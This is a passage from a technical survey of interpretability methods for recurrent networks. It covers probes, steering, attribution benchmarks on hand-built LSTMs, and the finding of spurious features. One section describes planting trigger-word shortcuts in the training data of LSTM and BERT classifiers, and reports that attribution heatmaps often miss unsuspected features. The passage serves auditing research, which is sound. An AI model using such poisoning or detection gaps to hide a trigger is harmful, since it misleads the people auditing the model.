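Stronger weight decay reduces the error in every case, but it must be applied during training, so it also changes the network. The LSTM's errors are well above the 10% that Maheswaranathan and colleagues reported for their LSTM. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different reviews, but choosing the nearest of 500 fixed points should fit better than always using zero.

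Despite these errors, the n-gram terms captured some of the networks' behaviour. Sun and Lu calculated how strongly the terms for 73 positive and 47 negative adjectives supported a positive answer, then did the same for the two-word phrases formed by putting "not" before each adjective. In the GRU and the LSTM, the phrase's term generally had the opposite sign to the adjective's, so the first-order terms already include the interaction needed for negation. This doesn't show that these terms determine the network's answer on a whole sentence, where errors build up over many steps.

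They also trained simplified networks that use the linear formula in place of the full update. The GRU-based version scored higher than an ordinary GRU on one set of film reviews (85.3% vs. 84.9%) and on IMDB (89.6% vs. 87.2%). It did worse at classifying relations between entities in a sentence and slightly worse at predicting the next word. These results suggest that an update linear in the previous state is enough for many tasks, which fits the later success of models like Mamba. They are not evidence about what a trained GRU does, because the simplified networks are new networks with their own weights.

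### A time component, an input component and a remainder

Aitken and co-workers proposed in 2021 a way to split states that needs no derivatives. It uses averages over a dataset:

$$h_t = \mu_t + \chi_{x_t} + \delta_t .$$

The time component $\mu_t$ is the average state at position $t$ over all sequences. The input component $\chi_{x}$ is the average of $h_t - \mu_t$ over all occurrences of word $x$. The remainder $\delta_t$ is what is left of $h_t$ after subtracting both components. Aitken and co-workers used this split to explain attention in encoder–decoder networks, which read one sequence and write another. They found that attention relied more on the time components in some tasks and more on the input components in others.

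For an audit of memory, the remainder is the part to examine. Suppose a state has a single entry and the network has read two words, first "very" or "not", then "good" or "bad". If all four combinations are equally common, the split is as follows.

| Input | State | Time component | Input component | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| not good | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
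| very bad | −2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| not bad | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The remainder accounts for 90% of the variance here. It contains the effect of the earlier word, which neither position nor the current word can explain. Similarly, the state after "The keys on the table" has one component for the fifth position and one for "table". If the state encodes that "keys" is plural, that information should be in the remainder.

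This is true only if the earlier words vary independently of the current one. If the dataset contains only "very good" and "not bad", the average state is 1.5, the input components are 0.5 and −0.5, and the remainder is zero. The network still responds to "very" and "not", but the split attributes their effect to "good" and "bad". A small remainder is therefore evidence that a state does not depend on earlier words only if the auditor has constructed the dataset so that those words vary independently of the current one.

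### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe asks less of a network than a linear model of its update does. It requires only that some property be readable from the state in a straight line. Researchers who work with LSTMs often call it a diagnostic classifier. For grammatical number, it computes

$$p(\text{plural}) = \sigma(w \cdot h_t + b)$$

and learns $w$ and $b$ from states whose correct label is known. Training it at one word and testing it at later words, as Lakretz and colleagues did, shows whether the network keeps the property in the same form.

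If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the state contains information that predicts the property, but the network may not use it. Suppose the probe uses direction $w$ and the output weights use a direction perpendicular to it. Moving the state along $w$ then changes the probe's prediction but not the network's current output. The change could still affect later outputs if the next update moves some of it into the direction the output weights use, so the auditor has to track it through several steps.

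In a 2018 study, Giulianelli and co-workers used a diagnostic classifier for number to adjust the states of an LSTM language model while it read a sentence, and the model then chose the correct verb more often. This is better evidence that the network uses number information than the classifier's accuracy is, because the adjustment affected the network's own predictions. It shows that the network can respond to number in this form, but it does not show that the network relied on the same direction before the adjustment. Removing that direction would be a more direct test.

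The dimensions best for reading a property are also not always the ones that affect the output most, as the comparison of probes with a sparse autoencoder on Mamba showed.

A failed probe is no proof of absence either. Suppose a state has one entry and stores two values, $b_1$ and $b_2$, each either +1 or −1, as

$$h = b_1 + 0.4\,b_2 .$$

If $h = b_1 + 0.4b_2$ and each bit is −1 or +1, the four possible states are −1.4, −0.6, 0.6 and 1.4. The sign of $h$ gives $b_1$. But as $h$ increases, $b_2$ goes from −1 to +1, back to −1 and then to +1 again, so no single threshold can separate its two values. A linear probe therefore gets $b_2$ right in at most three of the four cases, even though a network can recover $b_2$ exactly by finding $b_1$ first and subtracting it from $h$.

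### Onion representations

Csordás and co-workers showed in 2024 that trained networks can develop such a code. They trained GRUs to read a sequence of tokens and then repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, used the same directions for tokens at every position and distinguished the positions by magnitude, so one token might be stored at a large scale, the next at a smaller one, and so on. To repeat the sequence, the network can read the largest contribution, remove it and continue with the next.

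To test this, researchers tried to change one stored token and checked whether the network then repeated the new token in the right place. Interventions based on a separate linear subspace for each position failed in the smallest networks. Another intervention, which used a learned scaling factor for each position to subtract the old token and add the new one, mostly succeeded. In the largest networks, with 512 and 1,024 units, the linear interventions also worked.

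This result is a counterexample to the claim that networks store information only as directions. It doesn't show that magnitude codes are common, since the task was artificial and the larger networks had room for linear codes. For an auditor, it is a warning about networks, or parts of networks, that have to store many items in few dimensions. If a probe fails there, the auditor can use a nonlinear classifier to check whether the information is present in another form, and a swap to check whether the state depends on the input at all. In the example above, changing $b_2$ moves the state by 0.8, which is easy to detect without knowing the code.

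### Steering and reading out recurrent language models

Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activations. In one common version, the researcher runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in some behaviour, averages the differences between their activations, and adds that average during a new run. The method assumes that the behaviour corresponds roughly to a direction in activation space. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested it in 2024 on Mamba and RWKV, along with two methods for reading information out of intermediate layers. One was the tuned lens, a linear map trained at each layer to predict the model's final output. The other used probes to recover correct answers from models fine-tuned to give false ones under certain conditions.

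Most of these methods, developed for transformers, also worked on the recurrent models. Some worked better when they used the recurrent state, which summarizes everything the model has read. Linear directions are therefore useful in recurrent models much larger than the onion GRUs.

Successful steering shows that moving the hidden state in some direction is enough to change the output. The average difference used for steering may combine several properties that differ between the prompts, and a large vector can move the state to a region that no normal input reaches. Suppose an auditor adds the average difference between states after "keys" and states after "key", and the model then assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". To show that the model uses this direction in the original sentence, the auditor also has to show that replacing "keys" with "key" moves the state along this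 direction by a similar amount, and that removing the direction stops the verb from depending on whether the subject is singular or plural.

### Checks on a linear approximation

An auditor who wants to use a linear model as evidence can easily test it against the network by running both on the same sentences.

- **One-step error against a baseline.** The auditor calculates the error from the true previous state and compares it with the error of a model that repeats the previous state. If the two are similar, the linear model has explained almost nothing about the update.

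- **Error over the full distance.** If four words separate the subject from the verb, the linear model has to run through all four without correction. A low one-step error can't replace this test, especially when an eigenvalue is close to 1.

- **Error on the audited inputs.** An average over ordinary text can hide failures on rare but important words, as it would with "not". For an audit of agreement, the auditor should report separate errors for sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor, and for any other construction that the verdict is meant to cover.

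- **Agreement with a finite change.** The auditor replaces "keys" with "key" in both models and compares the resulting changes in the state. If $D$ is the change in the network and $\hat D$ the change in the linear model, the relative error is $\|D - \hat D\| / \|D\|$.

The last check can give a very different result from the others. Suppose the state has length 10, the linear model is off by 1 in each sentence, and replacing the word changes the true state by 0.5. The state error is 10%. But if the two errors point in opposite directions, the linear model's estimate of the change is off by 2, four times the size of the change. If the errors are identical, they cancel and the estimate is exact.

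The auditor should then repeat the comparison for the quantity that determines the answer, such as the score of "are" minus the score of "is". If the linear model predicts that the swap will make "is" score higher, but the network still scores "are" higher, the network's result takes precedence.

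## Testing the methods on networks and tasks with known answers

An auditor usually sees attribution scores as a heatmap of the sentence, with stronger colours for higher scores. A heatmap can look right even when the network ignores the word with the strongest colour. In "The keys on the table are", that word should be "keys", because a network that handles agreement properly uses it to choose the verb. But "keys" would also have the strongest colour if the network had defaulted to plural verbs and the method tended to favour the first noun of a sentence. Hao explains in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) that we can't tell from a high score whether the network relies on a word or the method is wrong, because nobody understands the network in the first place.

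Researchers test these methods on cases where they already know what the scores should be. They can train a network on a task where only certain inputs help predict the answer, although even an accurate network may not use all of those inputs. They can also write the weights by hand so that they know the mechanism exactly, but the resulting network may be unlike any trained one.

### Adding and subtracting two numbers

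Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs with a single hidden unit to add or subtract two numbers, $n_a$ and $n_b$, which appear in that order at random positions in a sequence. Each input in the sequence is a pair. At the two chosen positions, the first entry is $n_a$ or $n_b$ and the second is zero. At every other position, the first entry is zero and the second is a random number that the network should ignore. The correct answer is $n_a + n_b$ in one task and $n_a - n_b$ in the other.

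They trained 50 networks for each task on sequences of 4 to 10 positions. On test sequences of 13 or 14 positions, the mean squared error stayed below 0.0001, so these networks must use both numbers and almost nothing else. The scores should therefore be $n_a$ and $n_b$ for addition, $n_a$ and $-n_b$ for subtraction, and zero at all other positions.

The table shows the average percentage of relevance that each method placed on the two correct positions. The last column shows each method's score on the word-removal test on film reviews, scaled so that random removal scores 0 and occlusion measured in probabilities scores 100.

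| Method | Addition | Subtraction | Word removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 66 |
| Occlusion (measured in scores) | 99.8 | 25.4 | 96 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | 92 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 99.95 | 99.3 | 97 |
| LRP, half each | 54.1 | 42.3 | −3 |
| LRP, by absolute value | 18.0 | 15.1 | −1 |
| LRP, proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 15 |

Spreading relevance evenly over 13 or 14 positions would place about 15% on the correct two. The proportional and absolute-value rules do barely better than that even on addition, which is strong evidence against using them for LSTMs.

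The network can add without tracking order, by summing the first entries as they arrive. To subtract, it has to register which number came first, and Arras and colleagues argue that it does this through its gates. Occlusion and contextual decomposition both fail on subtraction, and their results vary widely among the 50 networks. Contextual decomposition's score for the first number had a slightly negative average correlation with that number (−0.26).

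Arras and colleagues suggest a cause for each failure but did not test either. For occlusion, they suspect that the missing number disrupts the network's computation, but this can't be the whole explanation. About three quarters of occlusion's relevance falls on positions that the network should ignore, and blanking one of those leaves both relevant numbers in place. The blank itself is a more likely cause, because every input in training had one nonzero entry, so a pair of zeros differs from the training data at any position.

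If so, replacing an input with another from the training distribution should work much better. The networks' typical error is below 0.01, so swapping one irrelevant number for another should typically change the output by at most about 0.02.

Arras and colleagues suspect that saturated gates caused contextual decomposition's errors. Such gates affect how the method divides the state but not the total. Another possible cause is the rule for sorting products. In subtraction, the effect of one number probably depends on gates that other inputs help to set, and the original rule gives the number no credit for its product with those gates. The signal-only rule does, and it placed 99.3% of relevance correctly. The generalised rule of Jumelet and colleagues might have done as well, but Arras and colleagues did not test it.

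Gradient times input has an advantage on this task because the correct answer is a linear function of the two numbers, with slopes of 1 and −1. Multiplying the slopes by the inputs gives exactly the desired scores. Its success therefore provides no evidence about how it performs on functions with flat regions, where gradients are least reliable. Arras and colleagues call their test "necessary (though not sufficient)" for trusting a method on harder tasks.

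Contextual decomposition does much better than gradient times input on the word-removal test, even though it misplaced half of the relevance in subtraction, where gradient times input was nearly perfect. One possible reason is that classifying reviews is closer to addition than to subtraction, since models that ignore word order do it almost as well as LSTMs. A sentiment LSTM is also far from linear, so the gradient at the actual input is a poor predictor of the effect of removing a word.

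### Two networks with the same answers

Hao wrote the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that their mechanisms were known in advance. Two of them do the same task in different ways. They read a string of the letters a, b, c and d and answer "true" if it contains a followed by b, b followed by c, c followed by d, or d followed by c, with any number of letters in between. For example, the answer for "acb" is "true" because b comes after a, even though c is between them.

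In one network, four units count how often each letter has occurred, and three more count the letters that complete one of the pairs. When the network reads b, it adds to the counter for b's that complete a pair only if that counter's input gate is open, and the gate opens only if the network has already read an a. The output uses only the three pair counters.

The other network simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next state according to the letter it reads. Each unit represents one combination of a state and the latest letter. At every step, the forget gate clears the cell, the current letter writes to all the units that represent it, and the input gate lets through only the unit that follows from the previous state. All information about earlier letters therefore reaches the new state through the input gate.

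Both networks classify every string correctly, so testing their answers can't distinguish them, but their heatmaps are very different. For the automaton, plain gradients, gradient times input and LRP give a score only to the last letter when they explain the predicted class. In "acb", the a therefore gets no score, although replacing it with c would change the answer to "false".

LRP fails here because Hao's version assigns all relevance to the signal and none to the gates. The content of the automaton's state comes only from the last letter, so LRP assigns all relevance to that letter. On the counter network, LRP assigns relevance to b but misses the a that opened the gate. The same signal-only rule did best in all three tests by Arras and colleagues.

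Hao did not test contextual decomposition, but we can work out from the method's sorting rules what result it would give on the automaton. A chosen letter other than the last affects the next state only by setting a gate that multiplies another letter's content. Both the original and the generalised rule exclude such products from β, so β for "a" falls to almost zero at the next letter.

Occlusion fails on the automaton in a different way. A blank writes nothing to the cell, and the forget gate clears the cell at every step, so a blank resets the network to its starting state of zero. Blanking the c in "acb" therefore also erases the a. The network then outputs "false", as it would for "b" alone, so c receives a high score even though deleting it would leave "ab", for which the answer is still "true".

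To compare the methods numerically, Hao took 100 random strings that contained at least one of the pairs. From each, he repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring letter and recomputed the scores until no pair was left. The table gives the average percentage of the string deleted, so lower is better.

| Method | Counter network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
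| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Plain gradient | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |

Integrated gradients performs close to the best possible result on one network but hardly better than random order on the other, the automaton. The automaton's weights suggest that this is because the method strengthens all letters gradually from zero, and until they reach about 62% of full strength, the gates treat every letter as if it were the first. For most of the path, the method is therefore measuring a network that retains no information about earlier letters.

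The deletion test can also hide errors. LRP assigns no relevance to the first letter of a pair, yet it scores 64.3 on the counter network, about the same as gradient times input. Deleting every letter that completes a pair destroys all the pairs, so a method can score reasonably well without identifying the first letters.

### How saturation blanks the scores

When an earlier letter determines whether one of the automaton's gates is open, that gate receives a value of about 14 or −14. At 14, the slope of the sigmoid is less than $10^{-6}$, so the gradient through the gate is nearly zero, even though a different earlier letter could close the gate.

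In the counter network, the gradient depends on how many a's the network has read. After one a, the input gate for completed b's receives about 4, and its slope is still large enough for gradient times input to give that letter a nonzero score. After two, the gate receives about 34, the slope disappears, and both a's in "aacb" score zero. Occlusion also gives them zero, but because either a alone is enough to keep the gate open.

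Hao also varied how strongly a letter saturates the tanh that writes to the counters. When the tanh's input is 8, its slope is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, and gradient times input scores every letter at practically zero. Integrated gradients still gives nonzero scores when the input is 64. But its heatmaps differ visibly for inputs of 8, 16 and 64, although the amounts written to the counters differ by less than 0.001 and the three networks give identical answers. A theorem guarantees that integrated gradients gives the same scores for any two networks that compute the same function. These networks compute very slightly different functions, so they don't violate the theorem, but they show that in practice its guarantee doesn't extend to networks that are almost equivalent.

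Another of Hao's networks reads brackets and predicts the next closing bracket. It keeps the unclosed brackets in a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first. After "[([]", the answer is ")", and the intended input is the "(". All three gradient methods, including integrated gradients, give every bracket a score of zero. One likely reason is that the units saturate almost as soon as the input rises above zero, so the few points that integrated gradients samples along its path all lie on the flat part of the curve. An auditor could detect this failure by checking the sum of the scores. LRP did best on this network, highlighting the correct bracket and giving weaker scores to the other unclosed ones.

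LRP has its own problem with values near zero. Hao's simplest network decides whether a string has more a's than b's by adding a fixed amount to a counter for each a and subtracting it for each b. When the counter returns to zero, LRP gives no relevance to any earlier letter. Hao made the gates slightly less saturated so that the counter would not return exactly to zero. The table shows how often those letters still received no relevance.

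| Gate input | Gate value | Accuracy | Blank scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.999 | 100% | 22.0% |
| 9 | 1.000 | 100% | 69.9% |
| 12 | 1.000 | 100% | 99.8% |

The last three networks perform equally well, but LRP's scores depend on how close the counter comes to zero. When the counter is much smaller than the ε in LRP's formula (0.001 here), ε absorbs nearly all the relevance.

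One could fairly object to the bracket network that nobody trains networks with gates this saturated or a hand-written stack. Counters are more realistic. Hao cites a 2018 result by Weiss and co-workers that LSTMs learn to use cell units as counters on their own, and the number units that Lakretz and colleagues found in a trained language model also need gates close to 0 and 1. Hao's tests don't measure how often the methods fail on trained networks, but they prove that a method can fail on a network that works perfectly.

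### How far researchers understand small trained networks

Ideally, we would test methods on trained networks whose mechanism someone has fully worked out. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center published in January 2026, shows how few such networks exist. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a sequence of numbers and report the position of the second-largest. These have no gates and use the update

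$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

ARC requires an explanation of a network to yield an estimate of its accuracy by reasoning from the weights, without running the network on examples. For a network with 10 parameters, ARC derived an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The largest network that ARC believes it "more-or-less" fully understands has 32 parameters and reads three numbers. A network with 432 parameters, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate, remains unexplained despite substantial effort.

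ARC did work out part of it. After rescaling, two of its 16 units approximately follow

$$u_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u_t + v_t), \qquad v_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t - u_t - v_t).$$

The sum $u + v$ is the largest number so far (or zero, if all have been negative). If the inputs are 1, 3 and 2, the pair $(u, v)$ goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), and the sums after each input are 1, 3 and 3. Three more units use this pair to compute the maximum with one input left out. ARC built a 99% accurate network by hand from such units, but could not match most of the trained network's units to those in its own design.

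We know what the state of this pair of units depends on, and the pair is a difficult case for attribution. After the inputs 1, 3 and 2, the derivative of the sum is 1 with respect to the 3 and zero with respect to the other inputs, but replacing the 2 with 4 would still change the sum to 4.

Readers reported further findings in informal, unreviewed forum comments. One reader set all inputs except the two largest to zero, and the network's accuracy rose to 100%. This doesn't change the correct answer as long as the second-largest number is positive, as it is in about 99% of random sequences. If the result holds, the network's errors come from the eight smaller numbers, so its final state depends on them in ways it shouldn't. The same reader reported that removing parts of the network almost always reduced accuracy sharply. Another reader closely approximated four of the units with a linear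 formula that uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared.

The zeroing experiment also shows that an audit doesn't need to meet ARC's standard. The reader learned something about how the network depends on its inputs without being able to derive its accuracy from its weights.

### Sensor data with known signals

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested more methods and architectures on artificial sensor data. Each example has 50 features measured at 50 time steps. In most of the datasets, a known block of entries is shifted up for one class and down for the other, while in some the block's position determines the class. Ten designs, which vary the block's size and position, are combined with seven ways of generating the background to make 70 datasets. The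 researchers compared ten attribution methods with random scores on LSTMs, transformers and convolutional networks, and reported results only for networks with more than 95% accuracy.

They removed high-scoring entries by replacing them with new values from the original background instead of blanks, so removal did not produce unfamiliar inputs. They could do this because they had generated the data themselves.

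The methods often found the correct time steps but gave high scores to nearly all features at those steps, including the uninformative ones. On LSTMs, for every method, removing entries in order of their scores reduced accuracy about as much as removing them in random order.

The benchmark also casts doubt on deletion tests. In most cases, the methods whose top-ranked entries caused the steepest loss of accuracy when removed had the lowest precision and recall against the known signal. A steep loss shows that the network needed some of the removed entries, but not that it needed all of them.

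Low recall is weaker evidence against a method than low precision. A network may need only part of the block to identify the class, so a method that leaves out the rest may be describing the network correctly.

An audit of text usually sums the scores within each word's embedding, so confusing the features within a time step matters less than it does for sensor data. When Ismail and colleagues rearranged the data into a single feature over many time steps, a convolutional network's heatmaps became much clearer. The poor results on LSTMs are more worrying for text, although the benchmark's LSTMs took 50 numbers as input at each step rather than words.

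To improve the heatmaps, they masked each time step in turn and measured how much all the scores changed. They then did the same for single features at the most important steps and multiplied the two results. With plain gradients on a convolutional network, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These are modest gains for many extra gradient calculations. The procedure also measures changes in the scores rather than in the network's answer, so it depends on the method it is meant to correct.

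*Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (2021) tested a different training method on the same benchmark. The method improved the heatmaps of convolutional networks and of LSTMs with access to earlier inputs, but transformers still had the worst heatmaps. Like other changes to training, it doesn't help with a network already in use.

### A recall task for Mamba

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, compared implicit attention with a known mechanism. In their task, a model reads pairs of keys and values, such as "A 6 B 3 C 7", and then a key, such as "B", for which it must return the value 3. They first designed a network that does this perfectly. A short convolution joins each token to the one before it, and the state stores each value under its key. When the model reads a query at position $t$, the weight of the token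 at position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{tj} = x_{j-1}^{\top} x_t .$$

Each token is a vector with a single 1, so the weight is 1 if the token before position $j$ matches the query and 0 otherwise. After "B", all the weight is on 3.

This network needs a state whose dimensions grow with the vocabulary. A trained model has to compress its tokens with a matrix $\tilde E$, which turns the weight into $(\tilde E x_{j-1})^{\top}(\tilde E x_t)$. Compressed tokens overlap slightly, so other positions receive small weights too. In a version that Koren and colleagues built from random vectors, these weights typically have magnitude $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the size of the state in each channel, or 0.125 for $N = 64$. The stored values do interfere with one another, so these weights are not errors of the attribution method.

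Koren and colleagues computed the weights of trained models of several sizes and found that they closely resembled the ideal ones, though they judged this by eye without calculating a score. Other evidence supports the mechanism. The compressed state resembled the ideal table of keys and values when they translated it back into the vocabulary, and recall failed completely when they removed the convolution.

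The result is encouraging for implicit attention, but the model was a simplified Mamba with one layer and no gates, decay or activation functions, so the implicit attention weights covered the whole path from the inputs to the state. In the tests of LaTIM on copying with the full Mamba, implicit attention computed from the recurrence alone ranked the source tokens much less reliably.

Even the ideal weights show only where the returned content comes from. They attribute the answer to the position of 3, although the model would not have found the 3 if the preceding "B" had been another letter. To test whether the answer depends on the key, an auditor has to change the key.

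### Which method failed on which computation

The table brings together the results for the arithmetic tasks and Hao's networks. A dash means that nobody tested the combination in these studies.

| Computation | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LRP, all to the signal | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two numbers | correct | – | correct | correct | correct |
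| Subtracting by order | correct | – | mostly on wrong inputs | correct | half on wrong inputs |
| Counting a's against b's | correct | correct | correct signs, uneven sizes | blank after a return to zero | – |
| Counting pairs with gates | misses repeated letters | close to best | misses repeated letters | misses the first letter of a pair | – |
| Simulating an automaton | last letter only | close to random | blank erases earlier letters | last letter only | – |
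| Keeping a stack of brackets | all zero | all zero | inconsistent | finds the correct bracket | – |

No method is correct in every row where it was tested, and the failures follow from how each method works. Gradient times input needs a function that is close to linear between zero and the actual input. Occlusion needs a blank that is neutral for the network. The signal-only rule works when an input matters through what it writes to the state, but fails when the input matters by setting a gate for something else. The accuracy of contextual decomposition depends on which gate products its rule assigns to the chosen words.

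A task doesn't determine which of these conditions a trained network meets, as Hao's counter and automaton networks show. A method's success on one network is therefore weak evidence that it will work on another, even if both networks do the same task equally well. The evidence is stronger if the auditor already knows something about the mechanism. For instance, the number units of Lakretz and colleagues store and preserve content in the cell, so they are more like a counter than an automaton. A method that works on counters is a reasonable choice for scoring "keys" in that network, though it might still miss a word whose only effect is to open or close a gate.

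Hao's two networks classify every string alike, so swapping letters has the same effect on both. Changing "acb" to "ccb" turns the output of each from "true" to "false", which shows that the output depends on the a, whether the network stores it with a counter or a gate. The attribution methods can help identify which letters to swap first.

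## Finding spurious features

An auditor who suspects that a model uses a spurious feature, such as the author's name at the top of a review, can simply change the name and see whether the answer changes. Unsuspected features are harder to audit because someone has to notice them before anyone can test them. Attribution scores can help with both tasks, but the evidence that they can confirm a suspicion is much stronger than the evidence that they can reveal a feature nobody suspected.

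In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers that were trained on the same dataset and were both good at recognising horses. Relevance propagation showed that one, a neural network, relied on the horse and its rider. The other, an older type of classifier, relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag.

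Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures and confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested. Cutting out the tag made that classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, while the neural network's prediction hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

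Text has similar shortcuts. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) cites two studies of sentiment classifiers that learned to largely ignore the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10".

### Planting a shortcut

To find out which attribution methods reveal such shortcuts, Bastings and colleagues planted some of their own. Their procedure has six steps:

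1. Choose a type of shortcut, for example a single word that determines the label.
2. Add texts that contain the shortcut to a real dataset, with labels that follow the shortcut instead of the text. Also make a test set in which every text contains it.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. Both should do about equally well on ordinary test texts.
4. Check that the first model obeys the shortcut almost perfectly on the special test set, and that the second model performs at chance there.
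5. Score the words of these test texts with each attribution method.
6. Measure how high the shortcut words rank.

They planted three types of shortcut, using invented words absent from the original data. In the simplest, one marker word means "negative" and another means "positive". In the second, the markers indicate the label only if a third word, the context word, is also in the text. In the third, both markers are present and their order determines the label. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted one of the words on its own into some original texts without changing the labels, so that neither word would predict the label by itself.

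The models were a bidirectional LSTM and BERT, a transformer, and the data were short film reviews, long film reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. All models trained on mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy on the special test sets, compared with 50% for models trained on the original data. On ordinary texts, the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

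The main measure is precision at $k$, where $k$ is the number of words in the shortcut:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \frac{|\,\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap \mathrm{shortcut}(x)\,|}{k} .$$

For each text $x$ in the test set $D$, this is the share of the shortcut's words among the $k$ highest-scoring words. A second measure, mean rank, is how far down the ranking one has to go to find all the shortcut's words.

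The table gives precision in per cent, averaged over the three datasets. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many copies of a text, each with random words masked. The "placeholder" is the unknown-word token in the LSTM and the mask token in BERT.

| Method | LSTM: one word | LSTM: word in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one word | BERT: word in context | BERT: ordered pair |
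|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 77 | 51 | 53 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| Gradient, mean of its entries | 37 | 33 | 36 | 41 | 42 | 42 |
| Gradient times input | 100 | 60 | 87 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 100 | 78 | 86 | 43 | 45 | 43 |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder baseline | 100 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 57 | 60 |
| LIME, 3,000 masked copies | 100 | 78 | 77 | 99 | 75 | 75 |

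No method is best for both BERT and the LSTM. Ranking words by the length of the gradient finds nearly every shortcut word in BERT, but in the LSTM it usually finds only one word of a two-word shortcut. On the toxicity data with a context word, finding both words requires checking the top 26 words of the LSTM's ranking on average, compared with the top 2 for BERT.

Small choices within a method matter as much as the choice of method. The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn each word's vector into a number, yet precision for BERT drops from above 95% to about 42%. For integrated gradients on BERT, using the padding token instead of the mask token as the baseline lowers precision on ordered pairs from 60% to 20%. Using 1,000 points along the path instead of 100 hardly helps. Each result comes from a single trained model, so differences of a few percentage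 points mean little.

The context word is hard for attribution methods because it favours neither label and only determines whether the marker counts. Gradient times input does worst here on the LSTM, with a precision of 35% on long reviews, although it finds single-word shortcuts perfectly.

The checks in step 4 don't show whether a model uses both words of a two-word shortcut. A model that ignored the context word could still pass, since every text in the special test set contains that word and no ordinary test text contains either word. For such a model, a method that ranked only the marker highly would be right. This probably doesn't explain the low scores, because integrated gradients ranked both words at the top, with 95% precision, on the toxicity data with the same LSTM. An auditor who repeats the procedure can find out whether the model uses the context word by removing it and checking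 whether the answer changes.

Bastings and colleagues did not test relevance propagation or contextual decomposition, so we can't infer from their results how these methods would rank on the same LSTM. An auditor can still use their procedure by planting a shortcut like the suspected one in a copy of the model and choosing the method that finds it most reliably.

### Features that nobody suspects

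Every text in the special test sets contains the spurious feature, which makes it much easier to find. If only 1% of real texts contain the feature, an auditor who reads heatmaps for 20 random texts has an 18% chance of seeing at least one text with it. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 texts, and the auditor still has to recognise the feature in the heatmap.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied this problem with X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as spurious only if adding the feature made it switch to the associated class in more than 85% of cases.

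If a picture contained the tag, heatmaps from the spurious model generally highlighted it. But heatmaps from normal models that did not use the tag also tended to highlight it, so highlighting does not prove that a model depends on a feature. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

To test whether heatmaps can reveal unsuspected features, Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from spurious and normal models on pictures without the spurious feature. If the heatmaps look alike, the auditor gets no warning. When the feature was a tag, three of the four methods had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, and the fourth scored between 0.64 and 0.75, on a scale where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and above 0.75 as high. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods fail to reveal the tag. The low scores support this only weakly,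 because they mean the heatmaps did differ. However, an auditor usually has no normal model for comparison, and a difference on pictures without a tag doesn't identify the tag.

Their study with 200 participants is more direct evidence. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. Without explanations, the median rating for the spurious model was 4. With explanations but no hint about spurious features, it was 3, a neutral rating, for every type of explanation. When the researchers told participants about possible spurious features, only TCAV lowered the median to 2. TCAV measures how strongly the model's answer responds to a concept that the user names in advance, so the user must already suspect a particular feature.

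*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and argues that some may be effective for unknown features.

Examining heatmaps for the whole dataset reduces the dependence on luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues' method, SpRAy, computes a heatmap for every example and groups similar ones, so a person only has to interpret the groups. Using SpRAy, they found that the neural network in their study recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added at the edges of the picture to make it square. Nobody had noticed this when inspecting heatmaps by hand. Changing the type of padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the finding.

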